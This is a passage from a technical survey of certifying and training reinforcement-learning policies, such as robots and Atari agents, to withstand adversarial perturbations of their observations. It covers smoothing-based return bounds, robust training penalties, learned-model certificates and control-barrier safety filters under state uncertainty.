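With the same numbers, the median return under attack is at least the 7.9th percentile of returns without an attack. An engineer can read that percentile from a sorted list of test results, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

Wu and colleagues warn that their proof of these two bounds does not cover an attacker who adapts during the episode. But Kumar and colleagues' lemma extends the percentile bound to such attackers, because the percentile formula is the same as their formula for a budget of ε√H.

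### Searching through every possible episode

CROP computes its tightest bound by searching over the actions an attacker might cause. For each state, the algorithm computes the attack radius at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. It uses these radii to list the actions an attacker might cause at each step under a given attack limit. It simulates an episode for every combination of these actions and takes the lowest return as the bound. It then raises the limit to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and continues the search from there.

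The result is a lower bound, subject to sampling error. In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that the bound equalled the return under an actual attack for a wide range of attack limits. In Pong, they could certify a non-zero score only for small attacks.

The amount of noise, σ, again has to suit the size of the attack. In Freeway, one network trained with Zhang and colleagues' method had a certified score of 3 against attacks of size 0.001 with σ = 0.005, but only 1 with a large σ. Against attacks of size 1.2, Oikarinen and colleagues' network had a certified score of 2 with σ = 0.75 and 1 with σ = 1.

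The computing time limits the method to short episodes or few actions. The searches took from a few hours to five days. In a driving simulation with five actions, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten actions. Wu and colleagues certified only the first ten steps there, although episodes can last 30. They also certified only the first ten steps in CartPole and the first 200 in the two Atari games. If rewards are never negative, the search can stop following an episode once its return reaches the lowest already found.

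The search also requires a deterministic simulator that can return to an earlier state, and its result holds for only one starting state. A robot among pedestrians meets none of these conditions, so the method is more useful for checking selected scenarios in simulation than for certifying a deployment.

Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error at each state, so the confidence in the whole result is 0.95^N if the attacker can act at N of the explored states. They expect N to be small in practice, but if the attacker can act at all 200 steps of a single episode, N is at least 200 and the confidence is practically zero. Reducing the chance of error per state to 0.026% would restore 95% confidence for 200 states, and would require only about 2.8 times as many noisy copies to keep the same allowance for sampling error.

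### Bounding the average through a divergence

An attack changes how likely different episodes are. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses this to bound the average return directly. It considers all episode probabilities within a certain distance of the original ones and looks for the lowest average return they can produce. If the distance is large enough, the bound is sound because it covers everything the attacker can achieve. It may be loose because it also covers changes that no attacker could make.

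They measure the distance with an *f-divergence*:

D(q‖p) = E_p[ f(q/p) ]

Here p and q are the probabilities of an episode without and with the attack, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(x) = |x − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which Mu and colleagues use for ℓ1 budgets. For ℓ2 budgets, they use the *hockey-stick divergence*, which depends on the total probability, under attack, of the episodes that the attack makes more than λ times as likely.

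There are infinitely many possible changes, but the equivalent *dual* problem has only two unknowns, ν and η:

lowest average = max over ν > 0 and η of ν · ( η − E_p[ f*(η + d − J/ν) ] )

where J is the return, d is the allowed divergence and f*(x) is the maximum of xy − f(y) over positive y. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice makes the result looser without making it wrong. Mu and colleagues choose the two numbers using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the expectation from 10,000 new ones with 99% confidence.

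The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of divergence. When the budget equals σ, the total variation distance is 0.38, so a success rate of 0.95 yields a guarantee of only 0.57. Policy smoothing guarantees 0.74 against every attack within the same budget, and the hockey-stick divergence can give the same figure if λ is chosen well.

Mu and colleagues report that their method certifies higher averages under ℓ2 attacks than Kumar and colleagues' method, especially in Freeway, but that this advantage shrank as they increased the noise. In Cartpole, their method took 0.016 seconds to compute a bound for one budget, compared with 0.039 seconds for Kumar and colleagues' method. The two methods took about the same time in Freeway.

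This improvement cannot come from a stronger guarantee against the attacker, because in Kumar and colleagues' worst-case task, which can be extended to any distribution of returns, their approach gives the exact average return under attack. A sound method that uses the same information can do better only by using finer score thresholds or a smaller allowance for sampling error.

The distance formula for the ℓ1 version, as printed in *ReCePS*, gives 0.32 for a budget of zero, when it should give zero. Li and colleagues, who build on the method, prove the bound 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1 instead.

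*ReCePS* also covers attackers who change a limited number of the robot's actions. It defends against them by making the robot deliberately take the worst action with some probability, both in training and in operation. The guarantee depends on these bad actions, but they reduce performance and would be unacceptable for many robots.

Both *ReCePS* and the later work by Li and colleagues simplify the calculation by letting the attacker change only the first observation. This would be a serious restriction without Kumar and colleagues' lemma, which justifies it for ℓ2 budgets with Gaussian noise. The lemma also covers ℓ1 budgets, because the ℓ1 length of a shift is never smaller than its ℓ2 length. Li and colleagues state their general framework for other norms too, but the restriction would need a separate proof for norms above ℓ2.

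### Certifying a risk-averse measure

A good average can hide a few disastrous episodes. Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-averse measure, the *exponential utility* of the return R:

U = (1/β) · ln E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

For values of β near zero, U is approximately the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so a more negative β penalises unpredictable returns more heavily. A certified utility also limits the chance of a very low return. If β is −0.6 and the certified utility is 10, the probability of a return of 5 or less is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works for one task may not suit another.

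Li and colleagues extend the dual method of *ReCePS* to this measure. They train policies with different levels of risk aversion and compare the policies' certified bounds at several other levels, including no risk aversion, so the level used in training can differ from the one the operator cares about. They test three simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad (noise of 0.05), CartPole (0.2), and a machine maintenance problem (0.5).

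Risk-averse training generally led to higher certified bounds than ordinary training, particularly for large budgets. This was true even when the bound was on the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They rose and fell similarly in the other two tasks, under both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine's wear is a number between 0 and 10, and at each step the robot either does nothing or repairs the machine at a cost of 2. If wear reaches 9, the robot must make a repair that costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear exceeds a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers this threshold, so a worn machine's wear is farther above it and a false reading is less likely to prevent a repair. But if the threshold is too low, the robot keeps making unnecessary repairs. This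 explanation fits the results, although Li and colleagues base it on the known form of the best policy and do not report the thresholds their policies learned.

The results for large budgets in Lunar Lander need a more cautious reading. Li and colleagues considered budgets up to 1, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. Kumar and colleagues' formula reduces a success rate of 0.95 to a guaranteed 0.01 at a budget of 0.2. Over most of the range, the certified value can therefore depend almost entirely on a policy's worst returns. Risk-averse training makes such returns less common, which may partly explain why it helped most there.

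### What smoothing costs

The robot always acts on noisy observations, so the guarantee lowers its performance even when nobody attacks. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed policies had much lower returns than ordinary ones when there was no attack, and were hardly more robust under real attacks. For Q-networks, they added a second network that removes some of the noise before the policy uses the observation. Across their tests, which included a related method for continuous actions, the new policies scored on average 2.16 times as much as earlier smoothed ones under the strongest attack.

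Their results also show that smoothed policies can look safer in tests than they are. The standard attack calculates its gradient on the observation without noise, but Sun and colleagues' version adds the same kind of noise as the robot does. The table gives average scores for their own smoothed Q-networks when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Attack that allows for the noise |
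|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues found their smoothed policies much more robust against an attack than the certificate guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. The Freeway result gives some reason to think the attack was weak.

The guarantee also requires many test episodes. If a robot takes 20 seconds per episode, 10,000 episodes require more than two days of continuous operation, and any change to the policy or the noise level means repeating them all. With only 100 episodes, 95 successes give a p of about 0.90, and the guarantee at a budget of 0.2 falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If an engineer tries several noise levels and reports only the best result, each test also needs a stricter confidence level.

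In practice, most of these episodes have to be simulated, and the guarantee then holds only for the simulated world. Errors in the simulator can affect the guarantee more than the clean success rate. If the true p is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the guarantee at a budget of 0.2 falls by 13 percentage points, from 0.74 to 0.61. A smaller set of real episodes with the same noise and no attack can provide a separate lower bound on p. These episodes have to include the starting positions, lighting and pedestrian behaviour that the robot will meet, because the formula accounts for the attack but not for changes in the environment.

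## Training policies that are easier to certify

Bounds on an ordinarily trained network are often too loose to use. Oikarinen and colleagues tested ordinary Q-networks on four Atari games, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They could certify practically none of the actions in the test episodes as ones the attacker could not change. With networks trained for robustness, they could certify at least 60% of the actions in every game and usually more than 97%.

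Ordinary networks are vulnerable, but loose bounds also make them harder to certify. In the two-action example, interval arithmetic treats the two units separately and gives a range of −0.20 to 1.40 for the value of going on, when the true range is 0.20 to 1.00. If training removed the first unit, h₁, the interval would be exact, at 0.20 to 1.40, but the predicted value for a pedestrian 1.3 metres away would rise from 1.0 to 1.4. If the old prediction was right, the network would be easier to certify but less accurate.

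Ordinary training does not favour networks that are easier to certify, because its loss depends only on the outputs for clean observations. Robust training adds a weighted penalty to the loss, often computed from bounds. Reducing this penalty makes the network less sensitive, the bounds tighter, or both. Training does not itself produce a certificate, which still has to be computed for each new observation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore reject the common name "certified defense" as misleading.

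### Penalising a change of action

The *state-adversarial regularizers* that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 penalise changes in the policy's action. For a Q-network, the penalty at state s is

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

where a* is the action the network prefers at s and c is a small margin. In the example, the network prefers to go on, but at 0.7 metres it rates turning 0.32 higher, so the penalty is 0.32. Once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the set, the penalty cannot fall further.

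For continuous commands, Zhang and colleagues use PPO, a common training algorithm. The network outputs an average command μ(s), and the policy adds normally distributed noise with covariance Σ. The penalty is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The training penalty measures how far a false observation can shift the policy's distribution of commands, because the theorem bounds the performance loss in terms of that shift. For deterministic policies, the penalty is the distance between the command chosen from the true observation and the one chosen from the false observation.

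Both formulas contain a maximum that is hard to compute. Training can either replace it with an upper bound from certification methods or approximate it by following gradients to find a bad observation. The gradient search amounts to training against an attack and may miss the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of a Pong network trained with bounds, but none of the actions of one trained by search. Both networks scored 21 with and without an attack. On Freeway, the network trained by search scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under one. The network trained with bounds scored 30.0 in both cases, and they could certify all its actions.

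### Penalising only costly mistakes

Keeping the action fixed is unnecessary when another action is equally good. RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, therefore weights each possible mistake by its cost. For a Q-network the penalty is

Σ over a of D(a) · max( 0, U(a) − L(a*) + ½D(a) )

Here a* is the action taken, D(a) is how much lower the network rates action a than a* at the clean observation, and U and L are the upper and lower bounds. The last term is the desired margin between the two ranges.

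With interval bounds, the penalty in the example is 0.15 · (0.58 + 0.20 + 0.075) = 0.128. Exact bounds would give 0.068, so nearly half of the penalty comes from the looseness of the interval bounds. RADIAL-RL uses them anyway because they are fast to compute. Its training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for Zhang and colleagues' method on the same hardware.

Each cell in the table gives the clean score, the score under a repeated gradient attack and the share of actions certified. All the values come from Oikarinen and colleagues' tests with perturbations limited to 1/255.

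| Game | Ordinary | State-adversarial | RADIAL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 30 / 0% | 1,238 / 1,237 / 97.6% | 1,350 / 1,350 / 98.1% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 / 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 / 100% | 33.2 / 33.4 / 99.8% |
| Pong | 21 / −21 / 0% | 21 / 21 / 100% | 21 / 21 / 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 / 0% | 45,870 / 44,300 / 60.2% | 44,495 / 44,445 / 99.4% |

RADIAL-RL scores higher under attack in three games and ties in the fourth, but only the state-adversarial networks for Freeway and Pong had every action certified. The other networks have no guaranteed return, because leaving even 0.2% of actions uncertified removes the guarantee.

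For PPO, RADIAL-RL changes the training loss. The new loss uses the lowest probability the policy could assign under attack to actions that turned out better than expected, and the highest it could assign to those that turned out worse.

### Looking beyond the next action

These penalties treat each step separately and ignore the danger of later attacks. WocaR-RL, the 2022 method of Liang and colleagues, therefore uses their second network, which estimates Q-values under a lasting attack, to guide training. It adds the loss

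− Σ over a of π(a | s) · Q_worst(s, a)

which rewards the policy for choosing actions that stay valuable under attack. A further penalty discourages changes of action, with more weight on states where the worst action would be especially harmful.

On Walker2d, WocaR-RL, by Liang and colleagues, achieved 20% more reward under the strongest attack than PA-ATLA, a method that trains the robot against a learned attacker. It also needed about half the training samples and time. The PA-ATLA robot learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect was suited to one particular attacker. The WocaR-RL robot learned to lower its body instead. WocaR-RL does not certify the total reward the robot will earn under attack.

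*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduces Advis, a method that avoids the second network. Advis reuses episodes from ordinary training and reweights each one by how much more or less likely its actions would be in the worst case. It takes the worst-case probabilities from RADIAL-RL's formula. These probabilities need not add up to one, so the result is a training signal and not the return under any real attack. The weights also multiply across steps, so if each action became 10% less likely, a 100-step episode would keep only 0.003% of its weight. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and raises the attack limit gradually.

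### Certifying return with a learned model

Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to certify a return for most tasks because the environment is too complex. In 2023 Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, in *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, tried to do so by learning a model of the environment. Their algorithm, CAROL, starts from a state and computes a box containing every observation the attacker could produce. It passes the box through the policy to get a box of commands, and through the model to get boxes of next states and rewards. It repeats this for several steps and adds up the lowest reward from each reward box. The training penalty is the difference between this sum and the return without an attack.

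Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that starts at 1 and a policy whose action equals the observed state. The reward is the state plus the action, and so is the next state, apart from noise that averages zero. Without an attack, the rewards over two steps total 2 + 4 = 6. If the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second state is between 1.5 and 2.5. The second action is then between 1 and 3. The first reward is therefore at least 1.5 and the second at least 2.5, for a total of at least 4.

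Boxes can grow quickly in a closed loop. For example, a cart might start within 1 metre of the centre, with a policy that moves it back by exactly its observed position. With an accurate sensor, one step brings it to the centre. But interval arithmetic treats the position and the movement as independent values between −1 and 1, so the computed bound allows the cart to end up 2 metres away.

The guarantee rests on an assumption about the model. For any state and action, the predicted next state must be within a margin ε_E of the real one with probability at least 1 − δ_E. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise whose size does not depend on the state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

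return under attack ≥ R̂ − √( V/(δN) ) − [ 1 − (1 − δ_E)^T ] · C

R̂ is the average of N computed bounds, V is their variance, T is the number of steps, and C is an upper bound on the damage from a model error larger than ε_E. With 20 samples and δ = 5%, the second term equals one standard deviation of the bounds. If δ_E is 1%, the third term reaches 63% of C after 100 steps, and C can grow exponentially with T.

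Yang and colleagues say that ε_E and δ_E can be measured when the model is built, but measurements on collected data do not establish them for every state, and an attack may lead the robot to states that are rare in the data. Yang and colleagues also set ε_E to zero in their experiments, so the certified figures apply to the learned model, not to the simulator it imitates.

These figures also cover only small attacks and short periods. The policies were trained with attack limits of 0.05 to 0.075, but the certificates assume a limit of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. CAROL's certified reward per step was higher than that of policies trained with the state-adversarial penalty or RADIAL-RL, but it was no longer good after 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and after 20 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. An episode normally has 1,000 steps.

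Yang and colleagues measured returns over full episodes, both with no attack and under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. The limits on the attack apply to each sensor channel after rescaling.

| Robot and limit | Ordinary, clean / attacked | State-adversarial | RADIAL-RL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3246 / 2874 | 3424 / 3214 | 3547 / 3100 | 3290 / 3201 |
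| Ant, 0.05 | 4052 / 406 | 5369 / 5327 | 4694 / 4479 | 5697 / 5362 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7706 / 2315 | 3194 / 3232 | 3687 / 3410 | 5822 / 3962 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3816 / 3617 | 4272 / 4444 | 2935 / 3023 | 3784 / 3774 |

CAROL did best under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, although its return without an attack varied widely on HalfCheetah. The results under attack probably overstate every policy's robustness, because this attack was far from the strongest on Walker2d in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

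### Training against attacks

An alternative is to attack the robot during training. This works for image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated robots performed very poorly when trained this way. The table gives returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. In the attacked-training column, the robots were attacked in half of the training steps.

| Robot and limit | Ordinary | Attacked in training | State-adversarial, bounds | State-adversarial, search |
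|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3704 / 1224 | 3523 / 1403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4487 / 2076 | 4912 / 2468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6401 / 4690 | 6624 / 6074 |

On these robots, penalties computed by search gave higher returns under attack than penalties computed from bounds. An engineer who wants only measured robustness may therefore prefer search.

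Later methods alternate between training the robot and training an attacker. Liang and colleagues note that this roughly doubles the computation and the number of samples.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attacks of a fixed strength are too strong in some places and too weak in others. A robot crossing a narrow bridge may be unable to learn anything if the attacker hides the edges, while on open ground it could cope with much larger errors. They allow only attacks that satisfy

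Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q-value is for the policy best suited to that level of attack. If an action is worth 100 without attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that a well-adapted policy could still get 68.

The parameter α also determines how much clean performance the robot should give up for safety. A safer action is preferable roughly when its worst-case gain is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. For α = 0.6, this factor is 1.5.

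The true Q-values are unknown, so a network learns to predict the return for different attack strengths. At each step, the algorithm finds the strongest attack that meets the condition, then draws a strength at random. These draws fall below that maximum 99% of the time and average about a fifth of it.

Schott and colleagues tested this only on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting and ℓ2 attacks of up to 0.2, and none of the resulting policies has a certificate. Policies trained with the best value of α, 0.6, had higher returns than those trained with fixed or uniformly random attack strengths, both without an attack and at every strength tested. With two other kinds of attack, policies trained for one particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

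Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak attacker against another. Testing any of these methods with a small set of attackers can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is. They tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. In these tests, Advis was the most robust of the methods they compared.

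Researchers usually rely on attack tests to evaluate trained policies, but Li and colleagues recently computed certified bounds for the policies produced by their risk-averse training.

### Removing weights from the network

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) studies *pruning*, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. Multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights gives an upper limit, L, on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero never increases L. Combining L with Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a bound on the loss under attack that pruning never makes worse.

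The proof does not fully support the title, because reducing the upper bound on the loss does not necessarily reduce the loss. For example, a network that computes 3d − 3d outputs zero whatever the distance d. Removing the second term reduces L, but the output becomes 3d, which an attacker can change.

The trade between clean performance and robustness appears in their second result. Compared with any chosen reference policy, the pruned policy's shortfall under attack is at most

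clean shortfall before pruning + K · S · ‖Δθ‖ + K · L · ε

where K is a constant, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the removed weights and S measures how strongly the policy reacts to their removal. More pruning tends to increase the second term and reduces the third.

The bound is as loose as the theorem it builds on, so an engineer cannot use it to choose how much to prune. With a discount factor of 0.99, nonnegative rewards, Pedley and colleagues' noise level and an attack limit of 0.075, the last term is informative only if L is below about 0.02.

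Pedley and colleagues combined pruning with the state-adversarial penalty and compared the pruned networks with unpruned networks trained with the same penalty. They measured returns under four attacks, not certified returns. A value of 1 in the table means no change.

| Robot and limit | Smallest weights removed | Clean / attacked | Random weights removed | Clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
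| Hopper, 0.075 | 30% | 1.00 / 1.26 | 90% | 1.00 / 1.33 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 70% | 1.33 / 1.24 | 30% | 1.29 / 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 90% | 1.02 / 1.23 | 85% | 0.90 / 1.35 |

Pedley and colleagues chose each level of pruning because it gave the best results in these same tests, which would produce some apparent improvement even if pruning had no effect. On all three robots, removing random weights gave higher returns under attack than removing the smallest ones, which their theory does not predict. The gains were also unreliable. When they removed the smallest weights on Walker2d, the worst of five training runs averaged only 53% of the unpruned baseline across the attacks.

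### Does robustness have to reduce clean performance?

In theory, a robustness penalty cannot raise the clean return of a policy that is already the best possible without an attack, and must lower it if the attacker can make two states that require different actions look alike. In experiments, however, clean return often rises. Zhang and colleagues' penalty increased the return on Humanoid from 5271 to over 6400, and they report that the improvement was consistent over repeated training runs. Ordinary training had probably not found the best policy, and the penalty made a difficult task easier to learn. Such gains are therefore weak evidence of how much return a well-trained policy would lose by being made robust.

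HalfCheetah is the clearest case of robust training lowering performance. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a clean return of 5566 for ordinary training, 4724 for RADIAL-RL and 4175 for the state-adversarial penalty. With an attack limit of 0.075, the ordinary policy still scored 5179, more than either robust policy. At 0.15 it fell to 1484, while the robust policies stayed above 4000. For an engineer who expected only the smaller attacks, robust training would have reduced performance without any benefit, at least against the attack tested. But the ordinary policy that Yang and colleagues trained for the same robot with a different algorithm fell from 7706 to 2315 at 0.075. Engineers therefore have to test the actual policy to find out whether it needs robust training, because the task alone does not determine this.

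Robust training may lose some clean return that would not have carried over to new situations anyway. Oikarinen and colleagues trained policies on 200 levels of the game CoinRun and also tested them on new levels. On the training levels, robust training with RADIAL-RL lowered the clean score from 8.31 to 7.12. On new levels, the ordinary policy scored 6.65 and the robust one 6.66, and under an attack of 5/255 per pixel they scored 3.36 and 6.67. In the game Jumper, robust training lowered the clean score by 2.10 points on training levels and by 0.37 on new ones. The ordinary policies had apparently learned details of the training levels that did not help elsewhere. Robots regularly meet situations they did not train on, so comparisons of clean performance should include such situations.

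## Filtering unsafe commands when the state estimate may be wrong

A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and replaces only commands that could take the robot out of a safe set. It needs neither bounds on the policy network nor accurate Q-values, so it can protect an uncertified policy. It does need a model of how the robot moves and an estimate of the robot's state. A sensor attack can make this estimate wrong, and a filter that assumes the estimate is exact may then let a dangerous command through.

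### Barrier functions and reachability

A *control barrier function* h assigns each state a number that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside. For many robots, its rate of change depends on the command u in a simple way:

rate of change of h = F(x) + G(x) · u

F is the change that would happen with a command of zero, and G is the effect of the command. The filter allows a command only if

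F(x) + G(x) · u + αh(x) ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all, so the state never crosses the edge. If the policy's command violates the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a standing pedestrian and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. It controls its speed v directly. If d is its distance from the pedestrian, h can be d − 0.5, which falls at the rate v. With α = 1 per second, the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. At a distance of 1 metre, the filter reduces a command of 1 metre per second to 0.5, and the robot keeps slowing down as it approaches.

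A heavy robot cannot change speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include the braking distance. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, h could be d − 0.5 − v²/2. Such functions are hard to find by hand for robots with many joints.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes one instead. It starts from a function c(x) that gives the current safety margin, such as d − 0.5, and repeatedly applies

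V(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) )

where w is a disturbance such as wind or a modelling error. Once the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the best command and the disturbance is always the worst. The heavy robot has V = 0 when it moves at 1 metre per second and is 1 metre away, because it can only just stop in time. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe.

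A filter based on V intervenes only when a command could make V negative at the next step, which is usually later than a filter based on a barrier function would intervene. V is hard to store because the standard method uses a grid over all states. With 100 values per dimension, four dimensions require 10⁸ entries. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, and would require 10²⁸ entries.

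### When different states require opposite commands

When the state estimate may be wrong, a command is safe if it satisfies the inequality for every state the robot might be in. In *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) point out that the filter can ignore possible states outside the safe set, because if it has worked so far, the true state is still inside.

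If the sensor reports that the pedestrian is 1.0 metre away and an attack can shift the reading by up to 0.3 metres, the pedestrian may be only 0.7 metres away, so the speed limit falls from 0.5 to 0.2 metres per second. The robot stops when the reported distance reaches 0.8 metres. If the sensor was right, the robot has stopped 0.3 metres farther from the pedestrian than it needed to.

This case is easy because every possible distance calls for the same response, which is to slow down. Nanayakkara and colleagues give an example where the responses conflict. A system drifts away from the centre at a rate equal to its distance from it, so x changes at the rate x + u, and it has to stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the filter requires

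1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0

Suppose the estimate is 0 and may be wrong by up to 0.6. No command is valid for every possible position, because u must be at most −0.067 if the true position is 0.6 and at least 0.067 if it is −0.6. With this estimate, a valid command exists only if the possible error is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58. Raising α to 10 would increase this limit to 0.91, but it would also let the system approach the edge faster.

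Even if a filter has a valid command now, there may be none later. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a second example with two state variables, each of which may be wrong by 0.5. Their filter always found a valid command when there was one, but from several starting points the system still moved into a region where none existed.

They address this by adding another barrier function that keeps the system where G has the same sign in every possible state. All of these states then require a push in the same direction, so a strong enough push works for all of them. If keeping G's sign fixed raises the same problem again, they add further barrier functions. The added functions exclude part of the robot's safe set. The theory also covers only systems with one input and assumes arbitrarily large commands, which no motor can deliver.

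### Strengthening the barrier condition

Checking every possible state exactly is often too hard to do many times a second. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, by Dean, Taylor and colleagues, replaces it with one inequality at the estimate x̂:

F(x̂) + G(x̂) · u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε · ( ℓ_F + ℓ_h + ℓ_G ‖u‖ )

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, and the three constants ℓ limit how fast F, αh and G can change with the state. The right-hand side is therefore the most by which the left-hand side could be lower at the true state than at the estimate. It grows with the size of the command because the command's effect is uncertain too. If the commands satisfy this inequality at every moment, the true state stays in the original safe set.

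Such commands exist everywhere only if, at every estimate, ε is below at least one of two numbers:

‖G(x̂)‖ / ℓ_G or ( F(x̂) + αh(x̂) ) / ( ℓ_F + ℓ_h )

Either the command must have enough effect, or the robot must be safe enough without one. For the drifting system with α = 1, ε can be at most about 0.15, although the exact condition can be satisfied up to 0.58. The first limit is lower because the constants ℓ are based on the fastest possible change and applied everywhere. Above the threshold, the measurement-robust barrier function does not exist. Engineers often let the filter violate the inequality slightly, at a penalty, so that it always returns a command, but this removes the guarantee.

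Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway whose lean angle a learned model estimated from camera images. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter at ε = 0.2. The theorem did not strictly cover the successful run, because the estimation error reached 0.201, just above ε. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants ℓ from a grid of sample points, which can give values that are too low.

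Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid having to know ε when they design the filter. Their *robust* barrier condition is

F(x̂) + G(x̂) · u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖G(x̂)‖²

where the engineer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. Commands that satisfy it exist whenever an ordinary barrier function does, as long as the commands themselves have no limits.

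The guarantee depends on how sharply the filtered command reacts to the estimate. If an error of size δ changes the command by at most Kδ, the original safe set stays protected as long as Kδ ≤ γ₁. For larger errors, the theorem protects only an enlarged set, in which h can fall as low as

−(Kδ − γ₁)² / (4αγ₂)

For the robot and the pedestrian, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1 reduce the speed limit to d − 0.8, and K is 1. The theorem guarantees the full 0.5 metres for errors of up to 0.2 metres, but only 0.475 metres for an error of 0.3 metres and 0.275 metres for an error of 0.5 metres. An engineer can compensate by defining a smaller safe set at the start, but has to know the error limit to decide how much smaller.

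Larger constants usually protect against larger errors but make the robot more cautious. In a simulated corridor, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that an ordinary filter failed with an error of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot was safe but stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow its path. Very large constants can weaken the guarantee because they make the command more sensitive to the estimate, which increases K.

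Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust the two constants at every step to make the enlarged set as small as possible. They drove a tracked robot around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. Without the robustness terms, it fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed constants, it was safe but deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds. Adjusting the constants reduced this to 16.6 seconds. A simpler version, whose constants depended only on h, had been safe in simulation but violated the safety limit on the real robot.

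The adjusted filter is easier to use than to certify. It samples about 100 states to estimate how much the command could change, and the sample can miss the worst state. The error limit on the real robot was a 95% confidence interval from its navigation software, but an attacker could cause larger errors.

### GUARDIAN: a filter that computes its own error limit

The barrier methods require a limit on the estimate's error, in the units of the state, such as metres. A limit on a pixel attack is expressed in brightness, and the same change in brightness may shift the estimate a lot in one image and hardly at all in another. GUARDIAN, by Rober and colleagues, recomputes the attack's effect on the estimate at each step.

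The robot has a neural network that estimates the state from the sensor data, and the attacker can change each reading by up to ε. Just after an observation arrives, CROWN bounds the network's output over every observation that could be the true one. The filter widens these bounds by e, the largest error the network makes on unattacked data:

possible states = [ lowest estimate − e, highest estimate + e ]

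If ε and e are correct, this box contains the true state. The filter then evaluates a command by its worst outcome over the box:

Φ(u) = min over s in the box and w of V( next state from s )

If the policy's command has Φ ≥ 0, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command that has the highest Φ. This replacement rule is CARRL's max-min rule with safety margins in place of Q-values.

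Even the highest Φ may be negative, because the box can include states from which no commands could keep the robot safe. Rober and colleagues prove that the robot still stays in the safe set if it starts there and two assumptions hold.

Under Assumption 1, every convex part of the region near the edge of the safe set has a direction in which changing the command never lowers V, whichever state in that part is the true one. For a robot near a wall, steering further away from the wall is such a direction. An engineer can check this assumption before deployment.

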